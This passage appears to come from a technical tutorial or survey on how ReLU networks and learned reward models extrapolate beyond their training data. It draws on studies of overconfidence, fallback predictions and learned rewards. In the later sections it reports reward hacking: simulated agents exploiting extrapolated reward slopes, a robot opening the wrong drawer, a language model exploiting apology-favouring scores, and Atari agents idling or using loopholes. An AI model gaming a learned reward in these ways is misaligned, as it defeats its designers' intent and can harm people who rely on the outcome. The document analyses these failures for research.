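Training on noise also lowered confidence on some real images from other datasets. With ACET, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, but on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like its training images, it stayed at 76.4%. The MNIST network's average confidence fell from 65.4% to 23.9% on pictures of clothing, but only from 82.1% to 75.2% on handwritten letters. Some of the remaining confidence on letters is reasonable, since a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero.

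ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, which are real test images with small changes that make the network misclassify them. Hein and colleagues hadn't expected this, because ACET never trains on such images. Average confidence fell from 100% to 36.9% on SVHN, but only from 99.9% to 85.4% on MNIST.

The theorem still applies to a network trained with ACET, because it is still a ReLU network. Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling test to see how far away the high confidence had moved:

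| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor for 99.9%, normal training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor for 99.9%, ACET | 3.0 × 10^15 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Clipped images above 95%, normal training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Clipped images above 95%, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

On MNIST the factor is so large that no real input will reach it. On SVHN it less than doubled, and half of the clipped images still got more than 95% confidence. The paper's text describes the factors as significantly higher with ACET, but its table gives 9.9 for both methods on CIFAR-100. So ACET removes much of the problem for valid images, but for unbounded inputs it at most moves the problem farther out.

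Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can solve the problem. They prove that the confidence of classifiers built on radial basis functions approaches 1/K far from the data, where K is the number of classes. A later paper, *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019), presents a method that can be combined with ReLU networks and guarantees low confidence far from the training data.

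Proofs are also useful inside the box, because the 11.2% for CIFAR-10 shows only that one search failed to find confident images, and a better search might succeed. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes a training method that provably guarantees low confidence around unfamiliar images, with almost no loss of accuracy even on CIFAR-10.

### Other measures of uncertainty

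The highest class probability is only one way to measure uncertainty. Many methods combine several networks instead, either by training an ensemble or by running one network repeatedly with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, ask whether such methods escape the problem. They study four scores:

- the highest class probability, after averaging if there are several networks
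- the class variance, which is the variance of each class's probability across the networks, averaged over the classes
- the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities and is highest when all classes are equally likely
- the mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks, and is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty

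In their theorem, a single input feature grows more and more extreme while the others stay fixed. This suits data such as hospital records, where one measurement may be far outside the normal range while the rest look ordinary. By the same argument as in the ray lemma, the input ends up in one outer region of each network. If the slope matrix V of every such region has no zero entries, all four scores converge to fixed values.

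In the last region, the difference between any two logits is linear, so it rises without limit, falls without limit or stays constant. In each case the softmax probabilities converge. All four scores are continuous functions of a finite number of these probabilities, so they converge too. This holds even if V has zero entries.

Ulmer and Cinà require V to have no zero entries because they make a stronger claim, that the gradient of each score shrinks to zero. Small changes to any feature, including the fixed ones, would then no longer affect the score. But the absence of zeros doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the logits in a region are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. V has no zero entries, but the gap between the logits is 2·x2, so the probability of the first class is sigmoid(2·x2), which still depends on x2 however large x1 becomes. The relevant condition is that one class has a strictly larger slope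 in the growing feature than all the others. Ulmer and Cinà do require different slopes in a separate result, which shows that a single network's confidence tends to 1 as one feature grows.

The example also includes the exception at decision boundaries. Its boundary is the line x2 = 0, which is parallel to the x1 axis, so increasing x1 never moves an input away from it. In Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, the scores far from the data were nearly constant except in sensitive bands along the decision boundaries. They argue that if a boundary runs at an angle to the axes, an input moving parallel to an axis eventually leaves the band. They attribute the parallel case to zero entries in V, but the example shows that equal slopes are enough. In one of their trained networks, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a V with at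 least one zero entry, all in a single region.

The theorem only rules out an uncertainty score that keeps rising with distance, so the score can still level off at a high value. Suppose an ensemble has two networks, and each becomes certain of one class far from the data. If they choose the same class, the class variance, entropy and mutual information all tend to zero, and the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network. If they choose different classes, the average prediction approaches 50% for each class, the entropy and mutual information both approach 1 bit, and the class variance approaches 0.25. These are the highest values possible with two classes, so a detector would correctly flag the input. Whether the final score is higher than the scores on the training data depends on how much the networks disagree.

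The half-moons plots are consistent with this. With Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information was lowest around the training data, but the zone of low uncertainty extended like a tube into areas without data. An ordinary ensemble shrank the tube, and an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, almost removed it. In Ulmer and Cinà's plot of a single network, temperature scaling made the uncertain band along the boundary more sharply defined, but the large confident areas remained.

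They leave open whether their results extend to GELU networks. The result on convergence along a ray does extend to them if the network has no normalization layers. When a unit's input grows without limit, GELU becomes practically equal to ReLU, and when the input settles at a constant, so does the unit's output. So if one layer's outputs approach straight lines along the ray, the next layer's do too, and so do the logits. The limit argument doesn't apply to features that can take only a few values, such as a patient's blood type, because they can't grow.

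## Why many unfamiliar inputs get cautious predictions instead

The theorem on certainty seems to conflict with many ordinary tests. For example, a network trained on photographs usually becomes less confident when given sketches of the same kinds of objects. *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is part of a general pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to move towards one fixed prediction, often close to the best one a model could make without seeing its input.

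### The best constant prediction

If a model had to give the same output f for every input, the best choice would be the f that makes the average training loss as small as possible:

average loss = (L(f, y_1) + … + L(f, y_N)) / N

Here y_1 to y_N are the training labels and L is the loss. Kang and colleagues call this f the optimal constant solution. With cross-entropy, it is the share of each class in the training data. If 70% of the training fruits are apples and the rest are melons, a classifier with no information about the fruit does best by always predicting 70% apple and 30% melon. With a squared loss, the optimal constant solution is the average label.

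Some regression networks output a mean and a variance, and are trained to maximize the likelihood of the labels under the normal distribution with that mean and variance. The best constant prediction is then the mean and variance of all the labels. This variance is usually much larger than the one the network predicts for a familiar input, so moving towards the constant on unfamiliar inputs also makes its predictions more uncertain. A network trained with a squared loss has no variance output, so its prediction only moves closer to the average label.

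### Eight datasets and some exceptions

Kang and colleagues trained image networks (ResNet and VGG) and a small language model, DistilBERT, on eight datasets. The test inputs included sketches and artistic renditions for a network trained on photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, blurred faces for a network that predicts age, and product reviews by new customers.

To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. For images, the classifier used features from a separate pretrained network. A score of 0.5 means it can't tell the two apart, and 1 means it always can. "Far from the data" here therefore means easy to distinguish using learned features, which doesn't require large pixel values. Across all three losses (cross-entropy, squared loss and the loss with a variance), predictions were generally closer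 to the best constant on test sets with higher scores.

The measurements have weaknesses. A test set can get a high shift score just because it covers only a narrow part of the training data, where the network works well. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone probably moves the average prediction towards the constant.

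Kang and colleagues found that the predicted variance rose as they rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs. The simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs shrink all the outputs wouldn't account for this rise. It could account for cautious classification, because logits near zero give every class nearly the same probability, which is the best constant prediction when the classes are equally common.

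The researchers also report two exceptions. On digits altered to fool the classifier, predictions were farther from the constant than on ordinary digits. Blurring faces moved the age predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise (scattered corrupted pixels) moved them away, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They don't claim to know exactly when a network will fall back on the constant.

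### How features shrink

In a trained network, a layer's weight matrix often responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs tend to overlap less with these directions, so their product with the matrix is smaller. This shrinkage builds up from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output.

For example, suppose a fruit classifier takes a small colour image with 3,072 values and has a single feature

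h = ReLU(w·x)

where w is a direction of length 1 that training has tied to melons. The melon logit minus the apple logit is 6h − 0.85. A melon image of length 1 that points along w gives h = 1 and a 99.4% probability of melon. If x has the same length but a random direction, its inner product with w is typically about 0.018 in size, because 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018. If the product is positive, the probability of melon is about 32%, and if it is negative, h is zero and the probability is 30%. That equals the best constant if 30% of the training fruits are melons. With many input dimensions, a random direction almost always has little overlap with a trained one.

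Kang and colleagues measured this in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. In the later layers, the product of weights and features shrank as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, and a smaller share of the features lay along the weights' main directions. When they replaced the weighted features in a late layer with zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the best constant prediction. They found similar trends with batch normalization, layer normalization and no normalization.

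They also give a theoretical argument for deep ReLU networks without biases, trained by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. If the network is deep and wide enough, each weight matrix responds to almost only one direction, and an input that misses this direction in even one layer produces an output near zero. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that unfamiliar inputs usually miss it. If the last layer has a bias, training sets it from the labels of the examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias matches the best constant prediction only if those examples have roughly the same class balance as the full dataset.

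### Scaled inputs and unrelated inputs

The certainty theorem and the theory of Kang and colleagues can both hold for the same network. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies the output by t. If an unrelated image gives a gap of 0.01 between two logits, the confidence is 50.2%. Multiplying the image by 1,000 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%. The certainty theorem describes what happens as t grows without limit, whereas the theory of Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of length at most 1 and concerns their direction.

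Large features are also necessary for certainty. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) proves that in any network with a linear last layer, a class's probability can tend to 1 as the input is scaled up only if at least one feature in the last hidden layer grows without limit.

An unfamiliar input is more likely to get a cautious prediction if it shrinks the network's features than if it enlarges them. Multiplying a familiar input by a large factor usually enlarges the features, while replacing it with an unrelated input often shrinks them.

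Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested scaled inputs on hospital records by multiplying one variable at a time by 10, 100 or 1,000. They measured how often an altered record got lower confidence than an ordinary one, which would be 50% by chance. For a ResNet adapted to tables, this happened in 47.9%, 30.6% and 13.2% of comparisons, so the network became more confident as the records became more extreme. Adding a term for unusually large activations to the detection score raised the last figure to 93.6%, which confirms that the features had grown. For a Transformer on the same records, the figures were 51.7%, 56.1% and 71.7%, so its confidence fell as the records became more extreme.

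A brightened image is also a scaled input, but its pixels soon reach their maximum value. After that, further brightening removes detail, and the image gradually becomes a different one. A different kind of image, such as a house number shown to a digit classifier, is an unrelated input. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared images with values scaled by a factor of 10, images from other datasets and adversarial images. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the unfamiliar image got the lower confidence:

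| Training data and network | Scaled | Other datasets | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected ReLU | 46.3% | 77.5% | 26.1% |
| MNIST, ResNet-32 | 52.5% | 98.3% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected ReLU | 14.3% | 57.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 88.0% | 88.4% | 0.2% |

Both networks gave less confident predictions on other datasets than on ordinary test images, although the difference was small for the fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 ResNet was also less confident on images scaled by a factor of 10. That factor is far from the limit in the theorem, and larger features increase confidence only if they raise one class's score more than the others'.

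A photograph of a shoe may activate few of a digit classifier's features, but a handwritten letter is made of the same strokes as digits and can activate many. This fits the results of Hein and colleagues, whose digit network was more confident on letters than on clothing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that an unfamiliar input need not produce unusual features or low confidence. One reason is feature collapse, where a network maps different inputs to nearly the same features. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that, in an idealised, maximally compressed network, training on a single domain removes all information about the domain from the features.

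Natural shifts don't always lower confidence either. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that a model trained on patients from one hospital was overconfident on patients from other hospitals. A model trained on data from several hospitals was less overconfident.

Newer work on tabular models gives indirect evidence of more cautious predictions on shifted data. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Its detector retrains the last part of a model to contradict the model's own predictions on new rows while still fitting familiar ones. These two aims should conflict less when the model is uncertain about the new rows, and they did conflict less for shifted rows on nine of ten datasets. However, the paper's theorem covers only severe shifts, and its condition didn't hold on any of the ten datasets.

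Rocha and colleagues accept Kang and colleagues' results and list bounded softmax outputs as one reason some networks settle on a constant instead of following a straight line. But a softmax output can also settle at 100%, so boundedness alone doesn't make a prediction cautious.

### What a learned reward falls back on

For a reward model trained by regression, the best constant prediction is the mean reward in the training data. If the training speeds in the vehicle example are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the mean reward is 4.6. Suppose the vehicle's reward model also takes a camera image, and an unfamiliar manoeuvre shrinks the model's features so that it predicts a reward of about 4.6. An agent that can drive at speed 10 for a reward of 8 has no reason to try the manoeuvre, but one that can only reach speed 2, for a reward of 2, would choose it even if it led to a crash.

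Kang and colleagues show how to make the fallback safe. Their agent sees an image and either names its class or abstains. It earns 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, any particular class is right for a tenth of the images, so the average reward for choosing it is

0.1·1 + 0.9·(−4) = −3.5

Abstaining has an average reward of 0, so an agent that relies on the best constant prediction abstains. In tests on four image datasets, agents that used networks trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar. They also increasingly outperformed ordinary classifiers, which almost never abstained.

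This caution depends on the rewards and on how the data was collected. If a wrong answer cost only 0.1, the average reward for choosing a class would be 0.01, and the agent would guess on unfamiliar images. If the training data recorded only the choices of an expert who was right 95% of the time, the average reward for each class would be 0.75 even with the original penalty, and the agent would also guess. The agent is cautious by default only if the training data includes enough bad outcomes.

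If a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons ignores its inputs, it gives both options the same reward c, so its predicted preference is sigmoid(0), or 50%, whatever the value of c. That is a sensible prediction for two unfamiliar options, and it gives an agent no reason to prefer either.

Comparing an unfamiliar option with a familiar one is riskier. Suppose a good familiar response has a reward 2 above the fallback level and a bad one has a reward 2 below it. The model then predicts that people would choose an unfamiliar response over the good one 12% of the time and over the bad one 88% of the time. An agent that produces bad responses would therefore gain reward by switching to unfamiliar ones, whatever their quality.

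Rocha and colleagues warn that a plausible constant prediction may be more dangerous than a diverging one, because it arouses less suspicion. Because an agent searches for inputs with high rewards, it can also find exceptions where the features grow, as the adversarial images show.

### Language models and unfamiliar training examples

Pretrained language models can learn a different fallback during fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a set of questions, some of which were beyond its knowledge. The model could learn to answer the familiar questions from what it already knew. For the unfamiliar ones, it could reduce the loss by learning which answers were common among them.

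One test used four-option questions. In training, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards 50% B and 50% C. When the training answers were spread evenly for both kinds of question, the predictions moved towards 25% for each option. The prediction the model fell back on therefore came from the unfamiliar training examples, not from the average over the whole training set.

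Reward models behaved the same way. Kang and colleagues trained them to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The predicted reward on unfamiliar inputs moved towards 1 when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and towards 0 when all were wrong. The same model design can therefore give unfamiliar inputs cautious low rewards or unjustified high ones, depending on a small part of its training data.

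They then tested how this affects an agent that writes biographies and plot summaries. One reward model was trained on texts by GPT-3.5, which contain correct facts that Llama 2 doesn't know, and it greatly overestimated the reward of unfamiliar texts. The other was trained on texts by Llama 2 itself. Llama 2 tends to make mistakes on topics it doesn't know, so the unfamiliar training examples mostly had low rewards, and this reward model didn't overestimate. After reinforcement learning with the first reward model, 53% of the facts in the biographies and 54% of those in the plot summaries were true. With the second, 64% and 80% were true.

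## How extreme values of familiar features become extreme learned rewards

In the vehicle example, the speed reward still follows R(x) = 0.5x + 3 above speed 10, the highest speed in the training data that judges compared, so R(20) = 13 and R(100) = 53. R(100) exceeds R(10) by 45, so the model's predicted probability that a judge would prefer speed 100 to speed 10 is sigmoid(45), or about 1 − 3 × 10^-20. Allowing for random answers from judges would cap this probability at 95%, but R(100) would still be 53, and the agent maximises the reward.

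Suppose the true reward matches R up to speed 12 and then falls by 2 for each extra unit of speed, because the tyres start to lose their grip:

R*(x) = R(x) − 2.5·ReLU(x − 12)

The true reward peaks at R*(12) = 9. An agent that maximises R drives as fast as the vehicle can go, so the outcome depends on the top speed. In the table, the loss is the highest true reward the vehicle can reach minus the true reward the agent gets.

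| Top speed | Predicted reward | True reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 14 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 13 | −7 | 16 |
| 100 | 53 | −167 | 176 |

With a top speed of 12, the agent earns more than it would by staying within the speeds in the data. With a top speed of 12.5 it earns 8, the same as at speed 10, and with any higher top speed it earns less than it would at 10. At speed 100 the model overestimates the reward by 220 points.

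### From a fitted slope to an extreme reward

The argument that other learned rewards behave like this one has four premises:

- The training data fixes the slope of the reward only inside the range it covers.
- Outside that range, the network continues the slope.
- The agent can reach inputs far outside the range.
- The agent searches for high reward.

If all four conditions hold and the learned reward increases in a direction the agent can move, the agent ends up far from the data, with a high predicted reward that no evidence supports. This is bad only if the true reward stops rising along the way.

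As the extra term −c·ReLU(x − 10) showed, data up to speed 10 does not determine the slope above 10. A designer can extend the range by collecting judgements at higher speeds. For example, the model predicts a reward 2 higher at speed 14 than at speed 10, but the true reward is 3 lower. Judges would therefore choose speed 10 about 95% of the time, and a few comparisons would expose the error. This becomes impractical with many inputs, because 20 features that can each be high or low give about a million combinations to cover.

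Whether the network continues the slope depends on c. The unit ReLU(x − 10) outputs zero on every training example, so gradient descent never changes its weights, and c keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it towards zero. If c starts out small or decays, the slope stays almost exactly 0.5. This fits the nearly straight lines that Xu and colleagues measured just outside the data. Kang and colleagues found that networks fall back to a constant instead, but this occurs when unfamiliar inputs shrink the network's features, and a higher speed enlarges them.

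Whether an agent can reach extreme inputs depends on physics and engineering. A vehicle with a top speed of 12 can't do any harm in this example. But the reward model receives a measured speed, which can be extreme when the actual speed isn't. If the sensor counts wheel rotations, an agent could get a reading of 100 by spinning the wheels on ice. Pixel values have fixed limits, but the clipped noise images showed that extreme predictions can occur within them.

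The search for high reward doesn't need to be clever. To find an isolated error, an agent has to stumble on it, but on a slope every small increase in speed earns a little more, so an agent that makes small changes and keeps the ones that pay off will climb all the way. Along a ray, the reward eventually follows the line

R(tv) = s·t + a

where s is the slope. If s is positive, going from t1 to a larger t2 on this line adds s·(t2 − t1), which is positive, so no point on it is better than the farthest one the agent can reach.

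The farthest point an agent can reach is best only if the output there exceeds every value before the final linear stretch. In the three-unit network from the ray table, the output in direction (2, 1) starts at 2, drops to zero and then rises as 2t − 2. An agent that can only reach t = 1.5 gets 1 there and does better at the origin, but an agent that can go past t = 2 should go as far as it can. A threshold like t = 2 always exists, because the output is bounded before the last bend and rises without limit after it.

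The same reasoning applies to an agent that controls several features at once. Inside a linear region with a nonzero slope, the agent can always increase the learned reward by moving a little further up the slope. The best reachable input is therefore either on a bend or at the limit of what the agent can do. Far from the data there are few bends, so the best input is usually at the limit.

### Why optimisation makes rare errors common

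A reward model can be accurate on almost everything an agent does and still be a bad target. Suppose an untrained vehicle drives at speed 9 in 999 of every 1,000 runs and reaches speed 30 in the other, on a steep hill. The model is exactly right at speed 9, but at speed 30 it predicts 18 when the true reward is −27. Its average error over all the runs is 45/1,000, or 0.045, so the model looks accurate.

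Developers often limit how far training can move an agent by subtracting a penalty from its reward. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the agent's new behaviour p differs from its original behaviour p0. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another must gain nothing, which requires

R(x) − β·log(p(x)/p0(x))

to be the same for every outcome x. Solving for p gives

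p(x) = p0(x)·exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each outcome's original probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its predicted reward. A small β means a weak penalty and strong optimisation. In the vehicle example, the runs at speed 30 gain a factor of exp(10.5/β) over the runs at speed 9:

| β | Runs at speed 30 | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
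|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 7.51 | 7.47 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 7.59 | 7.22 |
| 2 | 16% | 9.18 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 97% | 17.72 | −26.08 |

At β = 1 the model's average error has risen from 0.045 to about 44, although the model is unchanged. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) therefore judge a learned reward by the true reward that the resulting policy earns. A small prediction error on the original data doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the exponential weighting can amplify mild errors where the reward is large.

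A stronger penalty keeps the agent closer to its original behaviour, but how well this works depends on how quickly extreme outcomes become rare. If the original speeds follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the reward has a slope of 0.5 everywhere, the new speeds are also normally distributed, with mean 5 + 2/β, which is 7 at β = 1 and 25 at β = 0.1. If high speeds are less rare, so that each extra unit of speed is half as likely as the one before, then for β below about 0.72 the exponential factor grows faster than the probabilities shrink. In that case there is no best policy, because a higher speed is always better, and only the vehicle's top speed limits the agent.

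Higuchi and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the true reward can't exceed some maximum. They assume the same of the activation function in the network that learns it. ReLU has no maximum, so their guarantees don't cover the speed reward.

Optimisation also amplifies errors unrelated to distance from the data. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from camera images. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of its attempts and wrongly opened the upper one in 14.1%. Robometer gave the wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.61, close to the 0.64 for successes and well above the overall average of 0.32.

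Luo and colleagues use the formula for p(x) to derive that, under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is above the average over all outcomes. This rule predicts that both successes and wrong-drawer attempts will increase here. After training, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer attempts by 10.9. When they instead trained the robot on the simulator's record of task completion, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.6.

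They also used the rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a similar decoy cube beside it. The untrained robot chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. The rule predicted that training would increase decoy stacks in only one of three arrangements, where Robometer gave decoy stacks an average score of 0.67, against 0.55 for correct stacks. After training, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

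Luo and colleagues attribute these errors to Robometer recognising the action but not the object named in the instruction. Its scores can't exceed 1, so no outcome can gain more than a factor of exp(1/β) over another. A reward that keeps rising linearly has no such limit. Luo and colleagues say that under strong optimisation, the outcomes with the very highest rewards dominate. When the reward rises linearly, those are the farthest outcomes the agent can reach.

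Language models show the same amplification. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model kept exploiting this during reinforcement learning, and training collapsed.

One remedy is to update the reward model as the agent's behaviour changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model every few updates, giving more weight to training examples that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot training. But reweighting adds no new examples, so if judges have never seen speed 30, the reward model still cannot learn from it that this speed is dangerous.

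### Known features and features that never varied

An extreme speed is an extreme value of a familiar feature. Suppose judges preferred speed 10 to speed 6 in 88 of 100 comparisons. The estimated reward gap is then about 2, with a standard error of about 0.31, so the slope over those four units is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.08. Even with a slope of 0.35, about two standard errors lower, the line would reach 39.5 if extended to speed 100. More comparisons inside the training range would make the model look better supported without testing its predictions outside that range.

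A feature that never varied in training is a different problem. Suppose the reward model also receives the volume y of the vehicle's horn, and the horn was silent in every training run:

R(x) + w·y

Because y was always zero, the term w·y was zero for every value of w. The gradient for w is a multiple of y, so it was zero too, and w keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. Sounding the horn at volume 50 adds 10 points if w = 0.2, which is more than the whole reward for driving at speed 10, and subtracts 10 points if w = −0.2. The data doesn't favour either value, but it does show that faster is better up to speed 10.

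Setting the horn to the same nonzero volume in every run wouldn't help. Both options in each comparison would have the same w·y, which would cancel, so the judges' choices would still contain no information about w. This fits the large errors Xu and colleagues found in regression when one input was constant.

An agent can gain reward from weights that the training data never determined. If it can only make the horn louder, it gains only when w happens to be positive. If it can move a feature both ways, such as a mirror it can turn left or right, it gains whatever the sign of w by choosing the direction that raises the reward. The effect grows with the number of such features. Suppose 100 features never varied in the training data and have random weights of typical size 0.1. A move of length 10 in a random direction changes the reward by about 1 point, up or down with equal probability. The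 best move of the same length adds about 10 points.

With weight decay, w ends up near zero, so the horn has almost no effect on the learned reward. The agent then has no reason to use the horn, or to avoid it if the noise bothers people.

The two problems require different data. Judges need to see higher speeds to find out where the speed reward bends. To learn about the horn, they need runs in which its volume differs at least slightly. After that, a very loud horn is an extreme value of a known feature.

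### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Some methods rely on this kind of extrapolation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, usually by looking for one under which the demonstrator's behaviour is nearly optimal. An agent that maximises such a reward rarely does better than the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) proposes T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. If faster runs always rank higher, the learned reward rises with speed, and an agent that follows it can outperform the best demonstration.

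They tested T-REX on simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents. Five ReLU networks learned from pairs of short clips through the usual preference formula, and the agent received the average of the five rewards minus a standard penalty for large joint forces. The table gives the distance travelled:

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Agent trained on the true reward |
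|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 runs | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 runs | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 runs | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 runs | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 runs | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

When T-REX was trained on the nine worst demonstrations, the HalfCheetah robot travelled almost four times as far as in the best of them. It kept the demonstrator's crawling gait but moved faster, taking a familiar feature to a more extreme value. On Ant, with the better set of demonstrations, T-REX did much worse than the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues link this to the learned reward, which tracked the true reward less closely on Ant than on the other two robots.

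T-REX also beat the best demonstration on seven of eight Atari games, all except Hero, where it scored zero. Given demonstrations by human novices, it beat the best demonstration on three games but not on Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman, which require navigating a maze and balancing several goals. In those two games, doing more of what the better demonstrations did is less likely to be enough.

An agent can score highly even if the learned reward extrapolated incorrectly. When Brown and colleagues compared predicted with true scores on games played better than any demonstration, the two agreed well on five games but less well on Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. On Q\*bert, T-REX still scored about 32,000 against the demonstrator's 800, because the agent found a repeatable trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. On Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.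 The Atari agents received the learned reward only after a sigmoid had limited it to between 0 and 1, so only the robot tasks test a reward that can grow without limit.

D-REX, a follow-up method, avoids the effort of ranking demonstrations. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) train a network to imitate the demonstrator, run it with more and more random actions mixed in, and rank the runs with less noise above those with more. This assumes that the demonstrator is better than chance and that noise makes performance worse, which their measurements confirmed for nearly all noise levels. The agent then has to extrapolate from "less noise is better" to behaviour better than the noise-free imitation.

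On two robot tasks and seven Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration on all but Pong, where it averaged −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. Its average return exceeded the best demonstration by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah. On Q\*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Without Q\*bert, the average gain on the Atari games was 39%. These are the best results of three training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse. The Hopper returns also varied widely, with an average of 2,072 and a standard deviation of 1,574.

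Brown and colleagues also tested D-REX's predictions on runs better than the demonstrations, and on most tasks the predicted and true returns correlated fairly strongly. But the better runs came from agents trained longer on the true reward. An agent that maximises the learned reward can reach situations that never occur in those runs, so this test can miss the errors that matter most.

In one such error, the learned reward often gave a small positive amount just for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen of a game and collected it almost indefinitely. The total reward then increased linearly with the length of the game, a familiar feature that can become extreme. Brown and colleagues fixed the problem by adding runs in which the player does nothing and ranking them below all the others. This relies on knowing that, for this task, doing nothing is usually worse than trying.

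One experiment tested whether a reward for staying alive could explain D-REX's success by training agents that received only 1 point per time step. These agents scored about 17,000 on Q\*bert but 0 on Enduro and 1 on Seaquest, where a player can survive without doing anything. They beat D-REX only on Pong.

Later work has used the same noise ranking on tasks where performance is harder to measure. In *Explore 3D Dance Generation via Reward Model from Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) learned a reward for computer-generated dances and report improvements over pure imitation on several measures. Dance, though, has no obvious quantity that, like speed, should keep increasing.

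### When a continued slope is right

Continuing the slope was right for the simulated robots because their tasks were designed to reward moving forward as fast as possible. The benefit of speed has no peak, and the simulated body limits how fast the robot can go. The vehicle's reward also rises with speed up to 12 but behaves differently above that, so data that ends at 10 can't show whether the reward keeps rising.

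An agent that controls only its speed needs the learned slope to have the right sign, but not the right size. If the learned slope above 10 is 0.5 and the true slope is 0.1, driving as fast as possible is still the best choice. The size matters when speed is also penalized. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.3 points per unit of speed from the learned reward to account for fuel. The agent speeds up because each extra unit adds 0.2 to its reward, although the true net effect is a loss of 0.2. The robots in the T-REX experiments faced a similar trade-off, because they were penalized for large joint forces.

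The D-REX paper gives a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. It covers rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the activations in a network's last hidden layer, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The condition is

J(optimal) − J(demonstrator) > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here J is the total true reward, with each step counting slightly less than the one before, by a factor γ. The term ε_Φ measures how much the learner's features differ from those of the optimal agent over time, and ε is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. The guarantee therefore applies only if the demonstrator leaves enough room for improvement to make up for both. Because ε is a maximum, a single state with a very wrong learned reward can void the guarantee, even if the data contains nothing like it.

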